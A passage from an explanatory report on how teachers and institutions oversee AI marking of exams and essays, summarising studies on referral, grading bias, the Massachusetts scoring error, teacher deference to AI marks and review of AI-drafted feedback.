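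Referral by confidence saves far more time, because people review only the scripts the AI is most likely to have marked wrongly. The rest get the AI's mark without review. JCQ rules this out for coursework, and an awarding organisation regulated by Ofqual would need to ask the regulator before trying it.

*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, a membership body for organisations that use technology in assessment, describes one such project without naming it. The AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time over tens of thousands of answers, and answers it marked with low confidence were sent to people. The association presents this as a way to use examiners' expertise where it adds most. But on 20,000 answers, for example, 91% agreement would leave as many as 1,800 marks that differ from the benchmark. How well the arrangement works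 depends on how many of those answers people saw, which can't be worked out from the overall agreement figure.

The following example uses invented figures. An AI marks 1,000 scripts and gets 80 wrong. The system refers 200 scripts to reviewers, including 50 of the 80 with wrong marks, and the reviewers correct 70% of the wrong marks they see.

- Reviewers put 35 wrong marks right.
- They miss the other 15 wrong marks in the referred scripts.
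- The remaining 30 wrong marks are in scripts that nobody reviews.
- In total, 45 wrong marks reach students.

Reviewers catch 70% of the wrong marks they see, but only 44% of all wrong marks are caught. Even perfect reviewers would leave 30 wrong marks in place, so better training can solve only part of the problem. Referral is still much better than checking at random. A random 200 scripts would contain about 16 wrong marks, of which the reviewers would correct about 11. If people reviewed all 1,000 scripts and stayed equally alert, they would correct 56 wrong marks and leave 24, but they would have to read five times as many scripts.

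Referral therefore depends on a reliable signal, and the Brussels study is discouraging. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues looked at how much the AI's five scores for each answer varied, how far apart the highest and lowest were, and how far scores fell from their average. No threshold reliably separated real marking errors from harmless variation. One likely reason is that an AI can make the same mistake every time. If it misinterprets "factoring correctly" in the mark scheme, it may give five identical wrong scores, so the error wouldn't show up as variation.

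Comparing students' answers with one another may expose errors that repeated marking of a single answer misses. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) propose adding a second AI step after the AI has marked every answer to a question. This step sorts the answers into small random groups and checks each group for similar reasoning that earned different marks, scores that don't fit the mark scheme and unsupported feedback. It repeats this with new groups, merges the warnings and ranks them by seriousness, effect on the score and confidence. The instructor then works through the list and can approve, revise or reject each mark. Sapkota and Murshed measured how closely six AI configurations matched human marks on a discrete mathematics exam, but did not test how many errors the list would catch or how long it would take to review.

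Another option is to refer parts of every script to the teacher. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026) examined 92 diagrams that first-year students drew in a software design exam. Teaching assistants and six AI models scored each diagram against 40 criteria. The models matched the assistants about 97.5% of the time on whether a student had included the right basic elements, but only 55–60% of the time on three criteria about an element that came late in the exam question. The study suggests letting the AI mark the easy criteria and sending the difficult ones to a person.

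This method would avoid one unfairness of ordinary referral, in which only some students get a human marker, because a person would mark the same criteria for everybody. It requires a points-based mark scheme and a sample of human-marked work to show which criteria the AI marks less accurately. That sample may be out of date after the provider changes the model. The method would not work well for an essay with a levels-based scheme, where the marker has to judge the piece as a whole.

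Institutions that use referral should also have people mark a random sample of the scripts that were not referred. In the invented example, a sample of 100 from the other 800 would contain about four wrong marks, but could easily contain one or seven by chance. A single clean sample would therefore prove little, but several in a row over different exams would be reassuring.

### Watching the statistics without reading scripts

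The least demanding form of oversight involves no reading of scripts. Before marking starts, a team estimates the results using earlier years or the same students' marks on other papers. It then compares these estimates with the AI's average mark, the spread of marks, and the results for different questions and groups of students. If something looks wrong, the team holds back the results and investigates.

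Statistics can reveal problems that are hard to see one script at a time. A teacher who reads 30 essays may not notice that the AI has given everyone three marks too few, but a comparison with last year's average might show it. However, statistics are poor at finding individual mistakes. If the AI gives 40 students five marks too many and another 40 five marks too few, the average doesn't change. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy*, errors on separate criteria also tended to cancel out, so most of the models looked better on the total score than on the individual criteria. A student would still have received the wrong explanation for a reasonable total.

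People can also misread the distribution of marks. The account from Queen Mary University of London describes the tool's marks as more symmetrical and more tightly clustered than those from traditional marking, and presents this as a sign of greater reliability. But if AI pulls marks towards the middle, as in the research that Cambridge describes, tight clustering could also mean that the tool marks the best and weakest students unfairly. To tell which it is, someone has to read essays from both ends of the range.

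Monitoring therefore works better alongside the other arrangements than in place of them. It gives a student almost nothing to rely on in an appeal, because no person has judged that student's work.

### Repeating the teacher's earlier comments

A tool such as Graide suggests comments that the teacher has already made on similar work. Jisc compares the teacher to a master checking that an apprentice is following instructions. The teacher saves time only after the first 20 or 30 pieces, which take as long to mark as before, so a small class may be finished before the suggestions become useful.

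The check is narrower than in the other arrangements because the teacher only asks whether a suggested comment matches an earlier judgement. This is often quick to see when 80 students have made the same algebra mistake. But the teacher can easily forget to ask whether the earlier judgement was right, and one who has misread the mark scheme will agree with every suggestion. The best protection is for a colleague to check the first batch of comments before the software starts reusing them. The teacher should also look at work that gets no suggestion, since it may contain an unusual but correct answer, and be suspicious of a very ordinary comment on an unusual piece.

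### The same 120 essays under each arrangement

The table shows how long each arrangement would take for the lecturer's 120 essays, which take 30 hours to mark by hand. The minutes and the numbers of flagged or referred essays are assumptions, and the hours exclude set-up.

| Arrangement | What staff do | Hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first, full review | Spend 10 minutes on each essay | 20 | 33% |
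| AI-first, skim | Spend two minutes on each essay | 4 | 87% |
| Teacher-first | Spend 12 minutes on each essay, two of them on notes | 24 | 20% |
| AI as second marker | Mark every essay by hand and re-mark 18 | 34.5 | None; 15% more time |
| Referral | Spend 10 minutes on each of 24 referred essays | 4 | 87% |
| Statistics only | Spend an hour examining the marks | 1 | 97% |
| Repeated comments | Spend 15 minutes on each of the first 30 essays and 10 on each of the rest | 22.5 | 25% |

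In four hours, a teacher can either skim all 120 essays or properly review a fifth of them that have been referred. Referral is usually the better use of that time, because at least some students get a real review. But skimming records a teacher's approval for every student, so an institution that judges its oversight by counting approvals will favour skimming.

The teacher-first review takes four hours more than the full AI-first review, but it gives the university a written judgement on every essay, made without any influence from the AI. The extra time seems reasonable when the marks count towards a degree, but perhaps not for weekly exercises. If the university would otherwise have paid two people to mark every essay, which takes 60 hours, using AI as the second marker saves 25.5 hours, more than either review does.

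A school or university can replace the assumed minutes with its own measurements by running a small trial like the one in Brussels. After a few practice pieces, two or three teachers mark about 30 pieces both by hand and with the AI, in different orders, and record set-up time separately. Student Voice AI also suggests keeping the educator's first notes, the edits to the AI's draft and the final feedback together, which would show how the teachers used the time. An average review of two minutes is too short to read a 1,500-word essay in full, so the measured saving would come from skipping that reading.

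## What AI marking gets wrong and how well teachers catch it

A ten-minute review is worth the time only if the AI makes mistakes and the teacher notices them. Results from 2025 and 2026 studies differ on how common the mistakes are. On some exams, the best models come closer to the examiners' marks than a second examiner does, but at one university they put only about a third of essays in the right degree class. Few experiments have tested whether teachers notice the mistakes.

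### Marks pulled towards the middle

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Cambridge-led research on university essays. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash re-mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked out of 100. To give each model a fair chance, they tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, then used each model's best version on the other 608.

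The error depended on how good the staff thought the work was. In British degrees, a mark of 70 or more is a First, 60–69 a 2:1, 50–59 a 2:2 and 40–49 a Third.

| Mark from staff | Average AI mark compared with it |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | 11.6 points higher |
| 50–59 | 2.9 points higher |
| 60–64 | 1.7 points lower |
| 65–69 | 3.9 points lower |
| 70 or more | 11.9 points lower |

On these averages, an essay that staff gave 74 would get about 62 from the AI and drop from a First to a low 2:1. If staff marked two essays 10 points apart, the AI would mark them only 2.5 to 3 points apart.

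Some of this would happen with any second marker. When one examiner gives an essay 78, part of that mark may be luck, so another examiner will on average give it a little less. If two examiners' marks had the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the marks rise and fall together perfectly, a 10-point gap in the first examiner's marks would become about seven points in the second's. The AI's gap was less than half that, and its marks also varied less than the staff's at all three universities.

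The obvious fixes mostly failed. Telling the models not to bunch their marks improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse. Giving them the full mark scheme didn't help any model, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Stretching the marks out afterwards restored the spread but also magnified each mistake, so the average error grew. Adding a fixed amount to every mark was the only simple correction that worked. Claude was too harsh overall, and adding 3.9 points to each of its marks cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

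Averaging the three models was no more reliable than using the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All three were wrong in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were unrelated. Manchester Metropolitan was where the models agreed with one another most and with the staff least. A lecturer therefore learns very little when a second chatbot agrees with the first one's mark. The models' own confidence scores were also uninformative, so they would not help staff choose which essays to review.

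Accuracy varied a lot between universities. Depending on the model, the AI put 55–62% of the Cambridge work in the right degree class, but only 34–37% of the work from Manchester Metropolitan. The later analysis by Corsi and colleagues attributes only 12% of the gap in average error between those two universities to the mix of grades. In May, the researchers had suspected that the range of grades explained the difference, since Manchester Metropolitan's was the widest (University of Cambridge, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*). But the AI was less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan even on work of the same standard. The assignments, the students' writing or the local marking habits could be responsible, but the study does not show which.

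All the work was in psychology and came from 125 students who volunteered it, so results could differ in other subjects. A university that reads about a successful trial elsewhere still has good reason to run its own.

### Why a high correlation can hide wrong grades

Studies of AI marking often report how well its marks correlate with human marks. A high correlation means the AI ranks students in roughly the right order, but their grades can still be wrong. For example, an AI could add five marks to every essay, or pull every mark towards 60, and still correlate highly with human marks.

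| Lecturer's mark | AI that adds five | AI that pulls towards 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 (Fail) | 43 (Third) | 53 (2:2) |
| 47 (Third) | 52 (2:2) | 56 (2:2) |
| 58 (2:2) | 63 (2:1) | 59 (2:2) |
| 66 (2:1) | 71 (First) | 62 (2:1) |
| 74 (First) | 79 (First) | 64 (2:1) |

The first AI's marks correlate perfectly with the lecturer's, but it gives four of the five students the wrong class. The second AI's marks have a correlation above 0.99, but it gets three classes wrong. It passes the student the lecturer failed and gives the only First a lower class.

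*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports how Claude Opus 4.6 marked handwritten midterm papers in a computer graphics course in Saudi Arabia. On the 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, the correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.97, but the AI was too generous by an average of 0.68 marks out of 20. That is 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, enough to lift a 67 over a grade boundary at 70. The sample is small and had only one human marker, so the exact figure could easily change. AlGhamdi concludes that the system can assist with objective and short questions but should not replace the instructor's judgement in boundary cases or on drawings.

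Some of the AI's mistakes would be hard to spot without the student's paper. It gave credit for keywords when the student hadn't shown any understanding, misread which multiple-choice option a student had chosen after a correction, and looked at the wrong part of hand-drawn diagrams.

Errors around a pass mark can be very one-sided. In a 2024 study that AlGhamdi summarises, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk had GPT-4 mark 252 thermodynamics exams. When GPT-4 passed a student, it was right about 95% of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who deserved to pass. A teacher who checked only a few of the passes would have found almost no errors.

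A school should therefore ask a supplier how many students would have received a higher grade and how many a lower one. It needs these figures separately for strong, middling and weak work, because a single average could hide the errors in the table above.

### How much human markers disagree

An AI mark that differs from a teacher's isn't necessarily wrong, because two teachers often differ too. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. In their own study, the best model at each university reached 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. The Cambridge result falls within the range for human markers, and the other two are slightly below it. The comparison is rough because each assignment had only one agreed staff mark, so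 two lecturers' marks for the same work couldn't be compared.

Exams with two independent human markers allow a fairer test, and the AI does better on them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) used a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked each student's work out of 35, and their totals differed by 2.61 marks on average. That average ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair, so a student's result depended partly on who marked the work. The best AI setup, using Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two markers by only 1.64 marks. This comparison favours the AI slightly, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. In a stricter test that allowed for this, three AI setups still did better than a human marker.

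Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, reached a similar result with 32,534 answers to mock exams for 16-year-olds. The exams came from their employer, Medly AI, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical marks, with large differences counting more than small ones.

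| Subject | Agreement between two examiners | Best AI's average agreement with each examiner |
|---|---|---|
| English language | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

An AI can agree with both examiners more closely than they agree with each other. One explanation is that the AI doesn't share each examiner's individual habits and occasional slips, so its mark often falls between theirs. This is useful in a marker, but it doesn't make the AI right in any particular disagreement.

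The type of work probably explains much of the contrast with the university essays. Exam questions in maths, science and programming usually have points-based mark schemes, while the university essays came from 87 assignments with much broader criteria. The AI also did well on English essays, which doesn't fit this explanation, but that result rests on only eight questions and 899 answers. So far, schools have better grounds for trusting AI with structured exam questions than universities have for trusting it with long essays.

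### Harshness, leniency and the wording of the instructions

AI marking is not consistently harsher or more generous than human marking. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy*, most of the models were stricter than the teaching assistants, and one of them, Qwen3-80B, marked a criterion too low 5.6 times for every time it marked one too high. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes a study, with a co-author at Cardiff University, that found the opposite tendency. Harshness can also vary with the students' age. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models marked 9th-grade essays more harshly than the human graders did, but not 12th-grade essays.

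A consistent bias is the easiest error to correct once somebody has measured it. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that models were often harsher than people on grammar and writing conventions, and that a very small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this bias. Detecting biases in the marks for higher-level qualities usually took much larger samples. A department could therefore estimate the correction for grammar from a few essays, but should be slower to adjust the marks for those qualities.

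The wording of the instructions can cause far larger errors. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble to their instructions, like one an instructor worried about grade inflation might write. In it, they told the AI to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for incomplete or faulty work, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". They tested the preamble on 17 open models, which anyone can download and run. On the computer vision exam, 14 of the models were wrong by an average of at least eight marks out of 35. Three gave the class an average of less than one mark.

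The word "harsh" caused little of this. When the researchers changed the adjective, even to "fair", the results stayed bad as long as the other two sentences remained. The ban on partial credit contradicts a mark scheme that awards it, but the researchers couldn't establish that this conflict explained every failure. On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same preamble worsened the marking of 10 of the 17 models but improved that of the other seven, most of which had been too generous before.

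The leading commercial models held up better. None collapsed on the first exam, but instructions that look reasonable raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.43 marks to 4.43. A teacher would notice a class full of zeros but could more easily miss an extra two marks of error per student.

The AI's explanations also sometimes contradicted its marks. In two of the failed runs, the researchers read the explanations for work that had received zero. In 20% of cases in one run and 43% in the other, the explanation listed points for which the student had earned credit. A reviewer could catch such mistakes by comparing the explanation with the mark before opening the student's work.

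Earlier marking in the same chat can also change later grades. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast mark 50 reading reports by graduate students in software engineering. One condition used a fresh chat for each report, while the others kept all the earlier reports and grades in the conversation. When the history remained, the grades shifted significantly and the students' ranking changed.

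Zhou and colleagues also found that the AI was better at identifying the weakest reports in fresh chats, but their percentages correspond to five of the 12 weak reports, compared with three or four otherwise. A difference of one or two reports is too small to be conclusive. The shift in grades is better supported, and starting a new chat for each essay takes almost no effort, so teachers should do that rather than paste 30 essays into one long conversation.

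### Bias between groups of students

AI marking can be unfair to an ethnic group even when the AI isn't given students' ethnicity. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* describes a study at ETS, an American testing organisation, of 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Experts had marked the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, marked them again using the same guide, without information about ethnicity. Its average mark was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from the experts. It marked White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the experts did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower.

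The ETS researchers didn't know why. One possible cause is GPT-4o's tendency to mark towards the middle. Asian American students had the highest average from the human markers, and GPT-4o hardly ever gave top marks, awarding three 6s where the experts had awarded 732. If an AI marks down the best essays most, whichever group wrote more of them will lose the most marks. To test this, researchers would need to compare students from different groups whose essays had received the same human mark. If the gap disappeared, the AI would be unfair to strong writers in general, which would still be a serious fault but would need a different remedy.

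Writing style can also lead to unequal marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how two models responded to changes in style, such as informal language, in essays, maths answers and programming tasks. The changes led to large penalties in essays, but affected maths marks only slightly and programming marks hardly at all. Essays should sometimes be marked partly on style, but a penalty is unfair if the mark scheme gives credit only for the argument. It could fall hardest on students writing in a second language.

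The university essays showed a similar pattern. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including length, vocabulary and readability. The staff's marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the combined marks of three AI models to 20. Combining models makes such relationships easier to detect, so the difference is probably smaller for any single model. At Nottingham, the AI's marks were not generally more strongly related to these features than the staff's marks were.

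A teacher reviewing one essay at a time is unlikely to notice group bias, because a gap like the one in the ETS study is well within the normal disagreement between two markers.

### The Massachusetts error

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state English test didn't fit their essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders, and Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reviewed three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by a point or two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

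The state education department confirmed the fault, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A temporary technical problem had produced wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the department said the problem was resolved in early August. Full reports normally reach families in the autumn, so the preliminary results gave districts time to object, as intended.

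The state already had a human check. The AI was trained on essays that people had scored, and people also scored 10% of the essays after the AI to look for discrepancies. If that 10% was a random sample, it would have contained about 140 of the wrong scores among 75,000 essays, or fewer than one in 500. So few errors could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary disagreements between markers. The teacher in Lowell was looking at individual students' essays, where a zero for decent work is obvious.

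This case shows that a system can work well for nearly everybody and still give one child zero for work worth six, and that checking a sample may miss the error. The error rate was only 0.19%, and the cause was a technical fault, so the case isn't evidence that AI generally judges essays badly.

A dispute in Texas shows how hard it can be to prove an error without an admission like this. Dallas schools asked for thousands of state tests to be rescored, and about a third of the scores went up, according to Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A court was not persuaded that this showed a fault in the scoring, partly because written answers don't have precise scores. The court had a point, since some scores would also rise if people rescored essays first marked by other people. It would be more useful to know how many more rise when the first marker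 was an AI.

### The Greek experiment

The Lowell teacher had no part in approving the marks. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested what happens when teachers see a wrong mark and can change it. In an online survey, 1,339 working teachers in Greece each looked at one student exercise in their own subject. Each exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

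A list under the exercise showed which of its five parts were correct. In the harsh case four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the lenient case only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI grading system had. They assigned both the case and the label at random. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark.

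| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference with AI label (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 when 8 was fair | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 further away (0.104 to 0.496 further) |
| Lenient: 5 when 2 was fair | 1.930 | 1.813 | 0.108 closer (0.627 closer to 0.412 further) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought it came from an AI. The researchers put the increase at 22%, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 marks (out of 10) divided by 1.384. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject and county, and for characteristics such as age, experience and how generously they had marked an earlier exercise. Comparing the two groups' raw averages is also legitimate, and gives a smaller difference of 0.20 marks, or about 14%.

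When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide and includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. The lenient result alone therefore can't rule out deference to AI. When the researchers analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

Strong students may be left with marks that are too low, because the AI in the university study under-marked Firsts by nearly 12 points and the Greek teachers were less willing to correct an AI's harsh marks.

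### Which teachers deferred to the AI

In the harsh case, the effect of the AI label was statistically significant in these groups:

- teachers under 51, who were 0.463 marks further from the fair mark with the AI label than with the colleague label
- teachers with a master's degree or doctorate (0.442)
- humanities teachers (0.533)
- teachers who rated their technological skills highly (0.486)

The effect was small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their technological skills lower. It was larger for men (0.394) than for women (0.260), but the difference was not significant. No group showed a significant effect in the lenient case.

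The evidence is too weak to conclude that young, confident users of technology make poor reviewers. A significant effect in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The dividing line for technological skill was also high, at a median of 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so teachers in the lower half could still have thought themselves quite capable. Still, the results give schools a reason not to assume that their keenest AI users will catch the most errors.

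### Anchoring and deference to AI

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. A teacher who left the suggested 5 unchanged would be three marks from the fair mark. In the harsh case, teachers were on average 1.384 marks away even when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, so nearly half of the planted error remained. The AI label raised this to slightly more than half. In the lenient case, about 60% or more remained under both labels.

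Errors remained under both labels, which is consistent with anchoring, while the increase in the harsh case is extra deference to AI. Hiding the source of the marks might remove that deference, but the marks would still influence teachers' judgment. Having teachers assess the work before they see the marks avoids both problems.

Anchoring may not account for all of the shared error, though. Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark, so we don't know how they would have marked the work without one. Some might have given it a 7 anyway because they disagreed that four correct parts deserved an 8, and many teachers are reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10. The effect of the AI label did remain when the researchers repeated the analysis with the fair mark set one point higher and one point lower.

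The averages don't provide a catch rate either. An average distance of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers fully corrected the mark and the other half left it unchanged, or that every teacher moved it halfway to the correct mark.

### What the experiment leaves open

The list of correct and incorrect parts made the mistake much easier to see than it would be in an essay, because a teacher only had to count to four. If teachers leave errors in place here, they may well miss more in ordinary marking, where nobody has done the checking for them. But no real student was affected, the median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers may take more care when a pupil they know will receive the mark. The experiment can't show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

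Each teacher also reviewed only one exercise. In a real batch, most of the AI's marks may be acceptable, and a teacher who has agreed with 25 in a row may be less alert to the 26th. Unlike many marking tools, the AI in the survey gave no reasons or confidence score. The teachers were somewhat older and more highly educated than Greek teachers in general. The AI's suggestion was always wrong by three marks, so the results may not apply to smaller errors or to work near a pass mark.

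To try to explain why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers, after they had entered a mark, to rate the colleague or AI on ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions, and to rate how well they understood its reasoning. In the harsh case, perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and responsibility for about 47%. The figures add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

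Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The explanation also requires the AI label to raise the perceived ability of whoever gave the mark, but elsewhere in the paper, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, with a smaller gap in the harsh one. The finding that teachers left more of a harsh AI mark in place is much firmer than this explanation of why they did so.

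### When AI help improved the marking

AI suggestions can also improve human marking. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked 10 trainee teachers with no marking experience and five experienced teachers to mark 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The teachers first marked all the essays on their own, then saw the AI's score, confidence and explanation, and could change their marks.

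The study compared their marks with the official ones, using the same kind of 0-to-1 agreement scale as the GCSE study. The trainees' agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but with only five of them, the increase was not statistically significant. They also said the AI's help made marking quicker.

The AI alone scored 0.73, so although the trainees improved with its help, they would have done better by copying its marks. The experienced teachers with AI did better than either the AI or the teachers alone, which is what human review is meant to achieve. Both groups also did better than the AI on the essays where its confidence was low. That system had a separate component trained to estimate confidence, so this result may not hold for a chatbot whose confidence rating is simply part of its written response.

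The study had no group that reviewed the essays a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. It also didn't test what happens when the AI is badly wrong. Deferring to the AI mostly helped the trainees in Xiao and colleagues' study because the AI was usually better than they were, but it could only do harm in the Greek experiment, where the AI was wrong every time. Schools need to know whether their teachers can follow good suggestions and reject bad ones, and neither experiment measured both.

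Two registered trials could help show how well teachers catch AI marking errors, but neither registry entry contains results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers for *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. One group would mark without AI, another would see a suggested mark, and a third would see the same mark with a short explanation and some information about the task. Some of the suggested marks would be wrong. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of the error comes from anchoring on the suggested mark. Comparing the second and third would show whether an explanation helps teachers reject a wrong mark or makes it more convincing.

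The other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, planned to give 3,000 teachers a real handwritten script under different student names. A third would mark it without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. This would test whether AI reduces teachers' bias towards particular names, and whether a harsh assistant makes teachers harsher on real student work.

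## Approving written comments before students see them

To check a proposed mark, a teacher compares it with the mark the work deserves. A written comment takes more checking because it may make half a dozen claims about an essay, all of which the teacher approves with one click. Even if every claim is accurate, the comment may not help the student. It may be too long for the student to finish reading, hide the main problem among minor ones, or repeat advice that didn't help this student last time. The student may also take it as the teacher's opinion when the teacher never formed one.

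Teachers on a platform called Tutoria sent 77.8% of AI-written comments unchanged, according to *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 1,349 comments on short written answers, handled by 117 teachers, 57 of whom never edited one. Each comment still reflected a teacher's judgement of the answer, because the teacher had first tagged it as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the AI wrote its comment to fit the tag. However, the logs don't show whether teachers read the comments they left unchanged.

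When teachers did edit the AI's comments, they mostly shortened them, from an average of 48 words to 41. A few edits changed the message. In one, the AI had congratulated a student on an answer that the teacher then called "very generic and incomplete". In another, the teacher added a warning about possible plagiarism.

### The review, step by step

1. Read the student's work before opening the draft, and note what most needs to change. The teacher then has something to compare the draft with, and can notice if it misses the main problem.
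2. Check each claim against the work. If the draft says that the essay ignores producers, look for producers. Praise needs the same check as criticism.
3. Cut and rank the points. Several comments may come from one misunderstanding, such as confusing demand with quantity demanded, and a single explanation of it will help more than a note on every sentence where it appears. Good work may need only a line, or nothing.
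4. Add what the teacher knows about the student, such as last month's advice or how the student takes criticism. Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025), in *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, interviewed a special-school teacher who has some pupils who are thrown by negative marks on paper and others who dislike spoken feedback.
5. Decide whose name the comment carries. A teacher who has read the work and would defend every point in conversation can send it as their own, with a note about the AI's part. Otherwise the comment should go out as the AI's.
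6. Release it, if possible before the mark. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which sixth-grade students who received comments without grades were more motivated and did better than classmates who received grades.

The 10-minute review described earlier allows three minutes for checking and editing the draft. Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds, leaving just over two minutes to check the claims and make changes. A shorter draft would save time for both the teacher and the student.

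### The FeedbackWriter experiment

The most thorough test of reviewed comments ran in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan from January to April 2025. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built a system called FeedbackWriter for the course's 11 teaching assistants. The course had 354 students, and each assistant was responsible for one section. All 11 assistants had earned an A or A+ in the course and completed a semester of training in giving feedback, so they were probably better prepared than most people who review AI comments.

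For each of two essays, the students submitted a first draft, received comments and handed in a revision for a grade. The researchers randomly assigned the teaching assistants, along with their sections, to use either FeedbackWriter or a matching tool without AI for the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Both groups had the same detailed mark scheme and a bank of comments from earlier semesters.

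For each criterion in the mark scheme, the AI (GPT-4o) highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. If something was missing, the draft was usually a question that hinted at the gap without giving away the answer. The comment box started empty, so no comment reached a student unless a teaching assistant added it.

The teaching assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements. They reversed more than four per draft on the first essay but fewer than one on the second. The researchers attributed the drop to a clearer mark scheme.

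The teaching assistants were much choosier about the comments. The AI drafted one for each of 24,853 criteria across the essays, and they used 3,141 of these, or about one in eight, along with 1,348 from the bank. They edited 806 of the 4,489 comments (18%) after inserting them. The share that went out unedited was therefore close to Tutoria's, but here someone had picked each comment from a much larger number of drafts.

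Many of the edits made vague hints more precise. One student had called two kinds of milk "substitutes", while the mark scheme required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's question could have left the student thinking the point was covered, so the teaching assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Other edits quoted the sentence that needed work, or cut explanations because busy students skip long comments.

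Essays improved by an average of 23 percentage points between drafts with FeedbackWriter and 17 points without it. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the advantage at five points, about what an essay gains by meeting two more criteria. They compare this to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

But GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that had produced its comments. If it wrongly marked something as missing from an essay, its comment could prompt the student to add it, and its score could then reward the addition. A human expert who marked 60 of the essays agreed with 84.6% of its judgements, which supports the scores in general but doesn't rule out this advantage. People marked a quiz taken after the revision without knowing which comments each student had received, and the two groups'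 results did not differ significantly. The university's summary, France's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2026), says that such help can "improve learning outcomes", but its evidence is the better revisions.

Some of the gain may have come from students receiving more comments. On the first draft of the second essay, they got an average of 15.1 comments with FeedbackWriter and 7.5 without it, though the teaching assistants spent about as long either way. The experiment had no group that received the AI's comments unreviewed, so it cannot show how much the review helped.

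In interviews, the teaching assistants said the AI tended to be stricter than they were. Several preferred this, because they could easily dismiss a false criticism but might overlook a mistake that the AI had praised. The Greek experiment gives some reason for caution, since teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI.

### Poor marks, useful comments

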